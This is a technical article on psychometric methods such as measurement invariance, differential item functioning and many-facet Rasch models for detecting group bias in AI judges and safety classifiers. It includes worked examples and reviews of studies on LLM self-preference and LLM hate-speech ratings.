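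Most testers judge the change in fit between levels by limits that Chen proposed in 2007. CFI may fall by at most .010, and RMSEA may rise by at most .015. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* applies a version of the rule in which RMSEA can be replaced by SRMR, which summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations. SRMR may rise by at most .030 when the tester equates loadings and .010 when the tester equates intercepts. The boys' and girls' CFI fell by .004, well within the limit.

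Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) allows a change of .01 in all three indices. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) compare 68 countries and regions and accept a CFI drop of .02 and an RMSEA rise of .03 at the metric level. A judge could therefore pass or fail on the same data depending on the cutoffs, so the tester should choose them before seeing the results.

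None of these limits is in the units of the judge's scores. If the trait variance in the worked example is 1 and each error variance is 0.36, forcing the four intercepts to be equal across groups would lower CFI by about .09, nine times Chen's limit. If the grammar penalty were 0.2 points instead of 0.6, the same constraint would lower CFI by about .010, right at the limit, and the penalty would take 0.05 points off the average score. Whether that matters depends on the decision, so the tester should report the penalty in points alongside the change in CFI.

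A small change in fit also proves little if the model fitted badly to begin with. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, the configural CFI was between .896 and .905 when students were split by gender, by whether they were the first in their family to attend university, or by subject. Adding equality constraints lowered CFI by no more than .002 at any step, and the paper concludes that scalar invariance held for all three groupings. But the configural model's fit was borderline, so the equal loadings are weak evidence that the model measures the same construct in each group.

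Some researchers reject the invariance requirement altogether. Yang and Ma recount a dispute between Welzel and colleagues, who think the problem of non-invariance is overstated, and Meuleman and colleagues, who reply that it can distort means, rankings and associations in ways that look like real differences. Much of the dispute is about whether a failed test makes a comparison useless. For a judge that decides admissions, the narrower practical question is how many points applicants lose because of the failure, and at which trait levels.

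### Whole-number scores

Judges usually give whole numbers from 1 to 5, while the linear model treats scores as continuous and unbounded. At a trait level of 2, the model in the worked example predicts a score of 5.1, which the judge can't give. The problem is worse if a judge gives almost everything a 4 or a 5.

An ordinal factor model replaces each intercept with a set of thresholds, much like the graded response model that Choi, Park and colleagues used for prompt variants. The scalar level then requires every threshold to be equal across groups. Testing this can reveal that a judge's thresholds match for scores up to 4 but that its threshold for a 5 is higher for the focal group. A single intercept can't represent that difference.

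The fit limits may not work for ordinal models. According to the title of a 2019 paper by Xia and Yang, which Sühr and colleagues cite, what RMSEA and CFI indicate for ordered categories depends on the estimation method. A tester who applies Chen's .010 to an ordinal model therefore needs a simulation showing that the limit works for that method and number of categories.

Averaging repeated ratings gives more finely graded scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* put each question to a model 30 times. For the seven models whose probabilities are available, the average answer correlated at .999 with the expected answer calculated from those probabilities. The same calculation would work for a judge's scores. But averaging reduces random error, so a tester should use the same number of ratings in each group. Averages also can't show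 how much a single rating would vary in deployment.

### When only some criteria fail

If the scalar test fails, the tester may still be able to compare the groups using partial invariance, which keeps most criteria equal across groups and lets the others differ. McDowell, Heaney and colleagues (2023) define it for a five-item questionnaire as relaxing the intercept constraints on one or more items in any subgroup. In the worked example, the tester would let the grammar intercept differ and keep the other three equal. The model would then correctly estimate a trait mean of 0 and a grammar intercept of 2.9 for the focal group. Forcing all four intercepts to be equal would make the focal group look roughly 0.2 standard deviations worse.

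*Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) found that two of the seven items in a bilingual survey worked differently in the English form. Letting those two items differ between the forms left the other estimates essentially unchanged. The paper recommends that anyone comparing the forms do the same or use only the invariant items. It also notes that such comparisons are imprecise because the English form had only 232 records.

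Letting an intercept differ between groups corrects the estimated group difference but doesn't change the judge's scores. The deployed judge still averages all four criteria, so essays in the focal group still lose 0.15 points.

Partial invariance also depends on the remaining criteria being unbiased between groups. If two of the four intercepts were 0.6 lower in the focal group, a model with the other two 0.6 higher and a lower trait mean for that group would fit the data equally well. The tester would need outside evidence to choose between these explanations.

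With many groups, the method can fail. Yang and Ma reanalysed 69,534 people's answers to 12 questions about how trustworthy scientists are. The loadings were similar enough across the 68 countries and regions, but the intercepts were not, and a partial-invariance model failed to converge. They then used alignment, which allows many small differences in loadings and intercepts and favours solutions with only a few large ones. It worked for two of the scale's four dimensions.

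After alignment, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, by a median of three positions and at most 15. Most of that movement came from dropping two dimensions. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores on the two remaining dimensions, 36 places moved, by a median of one position, and the rankings correlated at .995. Alignment would suit a judge that scores texts in dozens of languages. Gordon, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups*, show how to apply alignment to items with several response categories.

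### A published example with simulated people

In December 2025, Cipriani and colleagues published four studies in which GPT-4o-mini answered questionnaires while impersonating people of a given age and gender and, in most of the studies, a given ethnicity. The model takes the place of the respondents and the questionnaire is the instrument, so the data are simulated survey answers, not judge scores. They still show how testers interpret the results from one level of testing to the next.

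One of the studies used a 25-item questionnaire on people's confidence in their digital skills, with 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women. CFI was .954 at the configural level, .953 at the metric level, .932 at the scalar level and .931 at the strict level. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by .001, but requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by another .021, more than twice the limit of .010 that Cipriani and colleagues had adopted. The strict step lowered CFI by only .001 more, but it built on the scalar model, which had already failed.

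Under Cipriani and colleagues' own rule, comparing the average confidence of the simulated men and women isn't justified. They acknowledge "limited evidence for scalar invariance", but they count the hypothesis as supported, and their abstract reports full invariance across gender for the simulated data.

The table adds the comparison between real and simulated people, and the results for two questionnaires that Cipriani and colleagues developed from simulated answers.

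| Questionnaire and groups | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI | Strict CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital skills, simulated men and women | .954 | .953 | .932 | .931 |
| Digital skills, real and simulated people | .953 | .937 | .906 | .819 |
| Shame about using AI, simulated men and women | .993 | .995 | .994 | .996 |
| Shame about using AI, real and simulated people | .980 | .972 | .961 | .000 |
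| Anxiety about AI, simulated men and women | .972 | .970 | .967 | .965 |
| Anxiety about AI, real and simulated people | .962 | .956 | .949 | .390 |

Both new questionnaires passed every level of invariance between simulated men and simulated women. Between real and simulated people, the scalar step for shame worsened model fit by .011, slightly over the limit, and Cipriani and colleagues accepted this as approximate invariance. Both new questionnaires clearly failed at the strict level, so the error variances of real and simulated answers differed greatly even where the loadings and intercepts were similar.

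Standards for acceptable fit can be flexible. On a fourth questionnaire, about noticing climate change, Cipriani and colleagues called a configural CFI of .894 unacceptable when they compared real with simulated people, but accepted .827 when they compared simulated men with simulated women. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered the CFI for simulated men and women to .640.

They also relay an objection from a colleague, B. May, that applies to all of these results. Every simulated respondent is sampled from the same language model, so much of the variation between them is sampling noise, whereas factor analysis assumes real differences between individuals. This is less of a problem for an AI judge that scores texts by different writers, because the texts really differ.

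### Comparing language models with people

In an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all long outdated. Each model answered as 100 different personas. With one factor per trait, the average CFI for GPT-4 was at most .78, and neither of the other language models did better. Sühr and colleagues concluded that a multi-group analysis was impossible because no model of human personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably.

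But human answers to the same questionnaire reached only .79 with one factor per trait, so that figure alone doesn't distinguish GPT-4 from people. A more telling difference is that the questions formed five clear groups in the human data but in none of the language models' data. Another is that adding a factor for the tendency to agree with everything brought the human fit to roughly acceptable levels, while the same factor model failed to converge on any of the language models' answers.

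In the 2023 results, Llama 2's answers had an average Cronbach's alpha of .94, which would normally indicate excellent reliability, but a one-factor CFI of .49. An LLM judge's scores on different criteria could likewise be highly consistent without reflecting the single trait that the tester assumes.

In their position paper of July 2025, Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a human sample and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues analysed GPT-4's answers separately, using principal components, and compared the result with published human figures, so this wasn't a multi-group test. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every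 time. The loadings suggest that the item works differently for GPT-4 than for people, but this comparison doesn't put them on a common scale.

Questions written for people may be only part of the reason for poor fit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses a questionnaire about behaviour specific to language models, such as refusing too often. Its five factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data, yet the strict confirmatory model had a CFI of .528, and a more flexible version reached only .646. The paper notes that such poor fit is common for broad personality questionnaires and relies instead on the replication as evidence for the factors.

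In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to using these tests on simulated personas because even human populations often fail them. They cite cross-country work in which CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below .90, and another study in which a personality questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures. They argue that to pass, a simulation would have to be closer to one human population than human populations are to one another, so failure is almost certain and doesn't show whether the simulation is improving. They consider factor analysis too fine-grained for the field's needs, and instead check whether simulated personality changes with age as it does in human surveys.

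That objection is reasonable if the aim is to track progress in simulation. It is weaker for judges, whose scores schools and developers already use to compare people and AI systems. If two human populations also fail the test, comparisons between their scores are in doubt too. The human failures are still a reason to report the size of each difference rather than only a pass or fail.

### What a test of a judge would need

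As of December 2026, no multi-group factor analysis of an AI judge's scores across the populations it judges appears to have been published. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses Rasch and differential-functioning methods instead. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, treats 6,005 prompt configurations as groups, but its language models are the test takers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human and model-generated test answers and states that it has not established invariance between the two sources.

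In the closest work, which is on images, *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) had GPT-4o rate each image 30 times on five dimensions of creativity, with the same instructions as the human raters. A one-factor model fitted to both sets of ratings had significantly different loadings and trait means for the two kinds of rater. This suggests that GPT-4o's creativity score doesn't mean the same as a human one. It can't show whether GPT-4o treats different artists alike, because the groups compared were raters. Even the configural level was doubtful, since two factors had fitted GPT-4o's ratings slightly better than one, and the difference in means has no clear interpretation when the loadings are unequal. The researchers then estimated creativity separately for each kind of rater.

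Suitable data for a proper test already exist. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) studied an automated scorer using writing from 2,394 people, who each completed two tasks. The scorer marks each task on four criteria: task fulfilment, grammar, vocabulary, and organisation. If the test provider had recorded first languages, a tester could compare the larger language groups, either by analysing each task separately or by accounting for each person having written twice. The results would be hard to interpret if the criteria were as highly correlated as those in Arena-Hard Auto.

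The tester should run the same analysis on trained examiners' scores for the same essays, because a lower grammar intercept in one language group can come from the writers as well as the scorer. Writers in that group may have weaker grammar than others of the same overall ability, and that weakness would lower the intercept just as a scoring penalty would. If the examiners' scores show the same 0.6-point difference, the writers may well differ, unless the examiners share the scorer's bias. If only the automated scores show it, the scorer is the more likely cause.

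## Finding the criteria and labels that treat matched cases differently

Factor analysis needs several criteria, but a safety classifier usually gives each text only one label. To check a single criterion or label, testers look for differential item functioning (DIF), in which cases with the same level of the trait get different scores in different groups. They match cases from the two groups on the trait, compare the scores within each matched set, and combine the comparisons.

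In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986), Holland and Thayer took a method that Mantel and Haenszel had published in 1959 for medical data and applied it to exam questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the GRE and TOEFL exams, adopted the method to screen questions.

### A worked example with a safety classifier

Suppose experts sort texts from two groups into three levels of harm, with 100 texts per group at each level. The table shows how many of these texts a classifier flags.

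| Harm level | Flagged, reference group | Flagged, focal group | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 50 | 65 | 15 | 0.54 |
| High | 90 | 95 | 5 | 0.47 |

The odds ratio divides the reference group's odds of a flag by the focal group's. At the low level the odds are 10 to 90 and 20 to 80, so the ratio is 0.11 / 0.25 = 0.44. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the levels into a common odds ratio:

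α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

At each level, A and B are the numbers of reference-group texts that the classifier flags and doesn't flag, C and D are the same numbers for the focal group, and N is the total, here 200. The numerator is 4 + 8.75 + 2.25 = 15 and the denominator is 9 + 16.25 + 4.75 = 30, so α is 0.5. This means that a focal-group text has twice the odds of being flagged as a reference-group text at the same level of harm.

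Overall flagging rates can hide this. Suppose the focal group had 160 low-harm texts, 100 medium and 40 high, and the classifier flagged the same share at each level as before. It would flag 135 of the 300, or 45%, compared with 50% in the reference group. A tester looking only at the totals might conclude that the classifier was lenient towards the focal group, although it flags that group more often at every level. Conversely, a classifier without DIF can have different error rates in two groups whose texts differ in harmfulness.

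The standardization index expresses the bias in percentage points. It averages the differences between the groups' flagging rates, weighting each level by its number of focal-group texts. In the original example it is 10 points. With 160, 100 and 40 focal-group texts at the three levels, it is 11 points, or 33 more flags than the same texts would have received at the reference group's rates. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain that ETS used Mantel–Haenszel to detect DIF and standardization to describe it. Using both also suits classifiers. The odds ratio is easy to test because it is fairly steady across the three levels, but a moderation team will find 33 extra flags easier to interpret.

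Both calculations assume that texts at the same level are equally harmful. With only three levels, texts at the same level can still differ in harm. If the focal group's medium texts were mostly near the top of the medium range, a fair classifier would flag more of them. Using finer levels reduces this problem but leaves fewer texts in each level.

### How large a difference counts

ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of α by −2.35 to put it on the scale it uses for question difficulty. For the classifier, −2.35 × ln 0.5 is about 1.63. A positive value favours the focal group in an exam, where the counts are correct answers, but here it means the focal group is worse off, because the counts are flags.

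ETS then sorts the results into three classes, ignoring the sign:

- Class A, negligible: the value is below 1.0 or not significantly different from 0.
- Class B, moderate: the value fits neither of the other classes.
- Class C, large: the value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1.0.

The standard error in the example is about 0.51. The value of 1.63 is more than three standard errors above 0, so it isn't class A. It is above 1.5, but it isn't class C because it is only 1.2 standard errors above 1.0, and significance requires 1.6 to 2, depending on the version of the test. The classifier's DIF is therefore class B. Four times as many texts with the same flagging rates would halve the standard error. The value of 1.63 would then be about 2.4 standard errors above 1.0, which would make it class C.

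A class B result can therefore come from a large bias and a small sample. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. The worked example suggests why. If the true value were 1.63, a sample of this size would produce a class C result only about a third of the time, and four times the data would raise that to about 70%. If the true value were exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates would fall below 1.5 however large the sample. A tester should report the estimate and its standard error along with the class.

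Dropping the significance test causes the opposite problem. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), part of a software library for measuring AI systems, flags any value above 1.0, ignoring the sign, without testing significance. With 25 texts per group at each level, the standard error would be about 1, and an unbiased classifier would be flagged about a third of the time. The code also divides the focal group's odds by the reference group's, the reverse of the ETS convention, so it would give −1.63 for the counts in the example. Anyone comparing results from different programs needs to check what a positive value means in each.

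### Differences that change with the trait

In the example, the odds ratio is about the same at every level of harm, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. Suppose instead that the classifier flags 20, 50 and 80 of the focal group's texts at the three levels, compared with 10, 50 and 90 in the reference group. It wrongly flags twice as many low-harm texts in the focal group and misses twice as many high-harm ones. But both sums in the Mantel–Haenszel formula come to 25.5, so α is 1, and the standardization index is 0. This is non-uniform DIF, and a method that averages over levels can miss it completely.

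*Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (Penfield, 2003) adds a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls with the trait. In simulations, a rule that combined this test with the Mantel–Haenszel test had good detection rates and few false alarms across varied conditions.

Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF in one model:

logit P(flag) = β₀ + β₁ × trait + β₂ × group + β₃ × trait × group

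The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and group is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. If β₃ is zero, β₂ is the size of the uniform DIF. A non-zero β₃ means the gap changes with the trait. With the harm levels coded −1, 0 and 1, the first example gives a β₂ of about 0.7 and a β₃ near zero, while the second gives a β₂ of zero and a β₃ of −0.81. The model can use a finely graded harm score without dividing it into levels. But unlike Mantel–Haenszel, it assumes that the log odds of a flag rise in a straight line with the trait.

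Both methods treat the matching score as if it were the trait. Item response models instead estimate the trait from all the criteria or labels together, and they allow some criteria to be more informative than others. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the model for the focal group as:

logit P(flag) = (a + γ) × trait + d + δ

Here a and d are the slope and intercept in the reference group, and γ and δ are the amounts by which the focal group's slope and intercept differ from them. The difference in log odds between the groups is δ + γ × trait, so DIF is uniform if only δ is nonzero and non-uniform if γ is nonzero. These cases correspond, respectively, to the lower intercept and the lower loading in factor analysis.

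Estimating the trait matters most when the groups truly differ. Sočan showed that, because of random error in the matching score, cases with equal scores can differ in expected trait level, so a true group difference can look like DIF. Wallin and Huang note that matching on the total score avoids this problem only under special conditions, mainly when every item is equally informative and none has DIF.

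*Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection and effect size* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014) reports simulations in which the simpler Mantel–Haenszel method had more power to detect uniform DIF than an item response test that compared the fit of two models. A tester with a few hundred texts and good expert ratings could reasonably start with Mantel–Haenszel and use logistic regression to check for non-uniform DIF.

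Rubric criteria usually have more than two possible scores. *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items* (Thayer and Zwick, 1994) discusses an extension of Mantel–Haenszel to ordered scores and ways to describe the size of the DIF. The standardization index also extends easily to these scores, because the tester can average the differences in mean score between matched cases.

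### Matching on scores that may themselves be biased

The safety example used expert ratings of harm as its reference measure. Without such a measure, a tester has to match cases on the judge's own scores, which may contain the bias being tested for.

The essay judge from the earlier example takes 0.6 points off the focal group's grammar scores and treats the other three criteria fairly. A tester checking its argument scores might match essays on their average score for grammar, organisation and vocabulary. The grammar penalty makes that average 0.2 points too low for the focal group. A focal-group essay is therefore slightly better than the reference-group essay it is matched with, and its argument score will be up to 0.2 points higher. The judge will seem to favour the focal group on argument and, when tested the same way, on organisation and vocabulary.

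The traditional remedy is purification, which ETS calls refinement. The tester removes from the matching score any criteria that look biased, then reruns the tests, repeating both steps until the set of flagged criteria stops changing. Grammar shows by far the largest gap here, so the tester would remove it, and the apparent favouritism on the other criteria would disappear.

Purification works less well when many criteria are biased. Zwick's review found that it improves detection when most of the DIF is in one direction but can reduce it when the biases are balanced, and recommended purification when the pattern is unknown. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013), in *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures in Mantel-Haenszel DIF*, concluded from simulations that purification doesn't always make the results more accurate. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Item Functioning via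 Robust Scaling*, notes that it fails to control false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction, which could be just one criterion on a four-criterion rubric.

Item response models have the same difficulty with anchors, the items a tester assumes are unbiased to put both groups on one scale. Wallin and Huang illustrate it with five yes/no items. The true biases in the focal group's favour, in log odds, are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the tester uses the last item as the anchor, the estimated biases become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the focal group's estimated average trait rises by 0.8. The three fair items now look heavily biased against the focal group, and the most biased item looks fair. Both sets of values predict exactly the same data, so more cases wouldn't help the tester choose between them.

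Halpin's method doesn't require anchors chosen in advance. For each item, it estimates how far apart the groups would be on the trait if that item were fair. The estimates from fair items should match, apart from sampling error, while those from biased items should differ. The method looks for the value that most items' estimates are close to and reduces the weight of items far from it, down to zero for clear outliers, which it flags as having DIF. In the five-item example, the estimates from the three fair items match, so the method would identify the other two items as biased.

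Halpin tested the method under difficult conditions by simulating biases of the same size and direction in up to half the items. The false alarm rate stayed acceptable until 7 of 16 items were biased. Mantel–Haenszel, a likelihood-ratio test and a penalised regression all deteriorated sooner. No method of this kind is guaranteed to work once half the items are biased. A tester with five criteria must therefore assume that at least three are fair, and a halo effect could easily make that assumption false.

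Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, use the method to measure how much DIF distorts the overall gap between groups. They compare the gap calculated from all the items with the gap from the robust method, and test whether the two differ by more than chance. In the five-item example, the simple average would overstate the focal group's trait by 0.28. For a judge that averages its criteria, testing the overall gap is often more useful than testing each criterion, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. When Halpin and Gilbert reanalysed 34 datasets from trials of educational programmes, accounting for DIF removed much of the tendency for programmes to look more effective on tests the researchers had written.

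Choosing anchors from the data can also build in part of the conclusion. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models a set of maths problems in 11 languages and a general-knowledge test in seven. Some maths problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while the ranks of others varied with a standard deviation of up to 92 places out of 250. They chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose ranks varied least, and concluded that the instability comes from particular questions rather than whole languages. But using these anchors had already removed any shift that affected a whole language, so their analysis could not have detected one.

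If a judge gives only one rating and no reference measure exists, there is nothing to match on. For that situation, *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a test that uses only the ratings and group labels, though it advises against using the test when several items are available. Such a test can detect uneven use of the rating scale, but it can't distinguish uniform harshness from a true group difference.

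### Many groups at once

A judge that scores five criteria in 30 languages has 145 possible differences from the reference language, and testing them one at a time would produce false alarms and missed biases. A common alternative, the lasso, estimates all the differences together with a penalty on each one, which shrinks small differences to zero unless the data clearly support them. But it treats every difference as unrelated to the others.

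The 2026 University of Washington dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* replaces the lasso with the group exponential lasso. This method groups the differences on each criterion and weakens the penalty as evidence of DIF in that group grows. If the grammar criterion clearly works differently in several languages, the method is more likely to detect a small grammar difference in another. In simulations, it found small differences that the ordinary lasso missed. It should help more when a flawed criterion affects many languages than when each bias is confined to one.

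The dissertation's other method, PrismEval, analysed the answers of five open-weight language models and treated the 6,005 prompt configurations as the groups. The configurations varied features such as the order and format of the answer options. Unlike a language or demographic group, a prompt configuration can change both how difficult a task is and how capable the model is. PrismEval therefore estimates a main effect for each feature of the prompt, then looks for tasks whose difficulty shifts in ways those effects don't explain.

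The models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks shifted in unusual ways, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. A tester who had run enough configurations could apply the same statistical model to a judge's rubric to distinguish a format that lowers every score from one that changes the meaning of a single criterion.

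### Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

Matching works the same way when the groups are AI systems. To measure self-preference, researchers often show a judge its own answer and a better one from another model, then record how often it chooses its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that the judge got these questions wrong, so it might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

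Their solution is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and leave the better answer unchanged. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference. In DIF terms, the cases are matched on the question and on whether the answer was wrong, and the groups are the judge's answers and other models' answers.

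They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the self-preference found by the original methods remained, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance. In one dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 had chosen its own worse summaries 49% of the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries 18 percentage points more often.

Some models had substantial biases that the average does not show. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the remaining self-preference of the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 23.3 points. These models are old by now, but the pattern is a reason to test larger judges rather than assume that size removes the bias.

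A larger model's wrong answers may also be more convincing than those of the models it is compared with, so some of the 19.3 points may reflect quality rather than authorship. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only models of similar accuracy and, separately, only answers that made the same mistake. The results were consistent but less precise. The match is weaker for open-ended tasks such as translation, where other LLM judges decided which answer was worse. Strong judges also leave few cases to compare. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 suitable maths problems.

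Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested for self-preference with a regression that adjusts for human ratings across the whole range of quality. It can therefore detect a judge that overrates its own good answers, which a test restricted to wrong answers cannot. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) uses the same regression to test whether judges favour answers from models that generate text the same way they do. With either method, the choice of comparison group affects what counts as bias. If a judge favours its whole model family, comparing its answers with those of another model from that family will cancel out much of that preference.

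### Exam questions on which people and chatbots differ

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used DIF to find exam questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots. The scoring was fixed, so the study didn't test a judge, but it shows how much the conclusions depend on checking the method. They gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, running each chatbot 20 times. They then matched the chatbots' answer sheets with those of students who had the same score on the remaining questions.

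Logistic regression flagged 20 questions across the two exams. Mantel–Haenszel flagged the same 20 and many others, but gave the opposite direction each time for those 20. On chemistry question 6, for example, students were right 92% of the time and chatbots 48%, although the two groups had similar overall success rates. Logistic regression indicated that the question disadvantaged chatbots, while Mantel–Haenszel indicated that it favored them. A reversal on all 20 questions looks more like a sign error in the Mantel–Haenszel results than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it.

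To decide which method to trust, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students in 50 datasets per exam, so any flagged question was a false alarm. They judged Mantel–Haenszel too noisy and preferred logistic regression, which produced no false alarms on the entrance exam. But Mantel–Haenszel flagged only 67 of 2,000 comparisons on that exam, or 3.4%, which is within the 5% its significance test allows. The logistic method also required a minimum effect size that was hard to reach by chance. A similar placebo test is easy to run on an AI judge by splitting the reference group at random, but it can't show whether a method reverses the sign of a real difference, because the two halves differ only by chance.

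The placebo test identified three chemistry questions that logistic regression flagged too often. All three had almost no correlation with the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such questions. They also acknowledge that some of the DIF may come from the test measuring more than one ability. If chatbots are weak at reading diagrams, a question with a diagram will be harder for them than for students with the same total score, even if nothing is wrong with the question.

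Two chemistry experts examined the flagged questions for explanations and concluded that chatbots did well where formal rules sufficed, as in assigning oxidation states, and badly where they had to interpret diagrams, notice subtle wording or carry out long calculations. The experts knew which group each question favoured and saw no detailed comparison with the unflagged questions, so they may have found features that are just as common in the unflagged questions. Mixing in unflagged questions and hiding which group each question favoured would have tested their explanation better.

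## Measuring how a judge's strictness changes with the group judged

Tests for differential item functioning examine one criterion or label at a time, but a judge's strictness across all criteria can also change with the group it is judging. Psychometricians study this in human examiners with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. An ordinary Rasch model explains each answer by the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds other influences, such as the rater, as Thomas Eckes explains in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009).

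For ratings in ordered categories, the model is:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = case − item difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

The left side is the log odds of rating k rather than the rating just below it, where Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of those two ratings. "Case" is the text's level of the trait. Item difficulty is how much of the trait a text needs to score high on that criterion, severity is how strict the rater is, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up to rating k. All four are measured in logits.

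Suppose a case is at 1.5, the item's difficulty is 0.5, the rater's severity is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2. The log odds of the higher rating are 0.5, so the odds are 1.65. For a rater 0.7 logits more severe, the odds are 0.82, about half as high.

To test whether severity depends on the group, the tester subtracts one more term from the log odds, with a separate value for each combination of rater and group. If the value for this rater and group B is 0.4, the log odds for a group B case fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the odds fall from 1.65 to 1.11. The ratio of the original odds to the new odds is 1.49, or e to the power 0.4, and it is the same for every case, item and rating. A ratio above 1 means a group B case must show more of the trait than usual to get a higher rating from this rater. Psychometricians call this group-dependent severity "differential rater functioning". Software such as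 the R function *analyze_dff* tests for it and corrects for testing many raters and groups.

A tester can't tell from one judge's ratings whether the judge is stricter with one group or the groups truly differ in the trait being rated. Using a panel of judges doesn't reveal a penalty that they all share. The tester therefore has to set the cases' trait levels using a reference measure, such as human ratings.

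The model also makes strong assumptions. If they hold, a case's estimated trait level doesn't depend on which raters scored it. But *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual versions assume each rater is equally severe with everyone and unaffected by the order of rating. The basic model also assumes that all raters respond equally sharply to quality, so it has no term for a judge that distinguishes good essays from bad ones less well in one group. Factor analysis would show this as a lower loading in that group.

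A judge can be strict in general without being stricter with one group. In a study of the writing and speaking sections of a German exam for foreign learners, Eckes found that human raters differed strongly in how strict they were but, as a group, showed no gender bias.

### Nine language models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Each comment has ratings on ten items, from whether its sentiment is negative to whether it calls for genocide. The corpus suits the purpose because its creators built the scale with Rasch methods. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the same items to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. A severe rater here raises its rating at a higher level of hatefulness, so it flags fewer comments.

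They first built a scale from the LLMs' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The milder items, such as disrespect and insult, were also spaced similarly on both scales. But the gaps between the most severe items (dehumanisation, violence and genocide) were much wider on the LLM scale, which suggests that the LLMs needed far more before they would agree that a comment did these things. The general question of whether a comment is hate speech, however, was easier to endorse on the LLM scale.

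The LLMs also used the answer options on the severe items inconsistently. A comment should have to be more extreme to get "strongly agree" than "agree", but the estimated thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no clear order. This problem did not show up in the agreement among the LLMs, whose Krippendorff's alpha on the violence item was 0.758. People had trouble with these options too, and the human scale merges the genocide item's five answers into two.

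To compare the LLMs with people, Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings. They used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human rater, so they flagged comments more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index, so more capable models tended to flag less.

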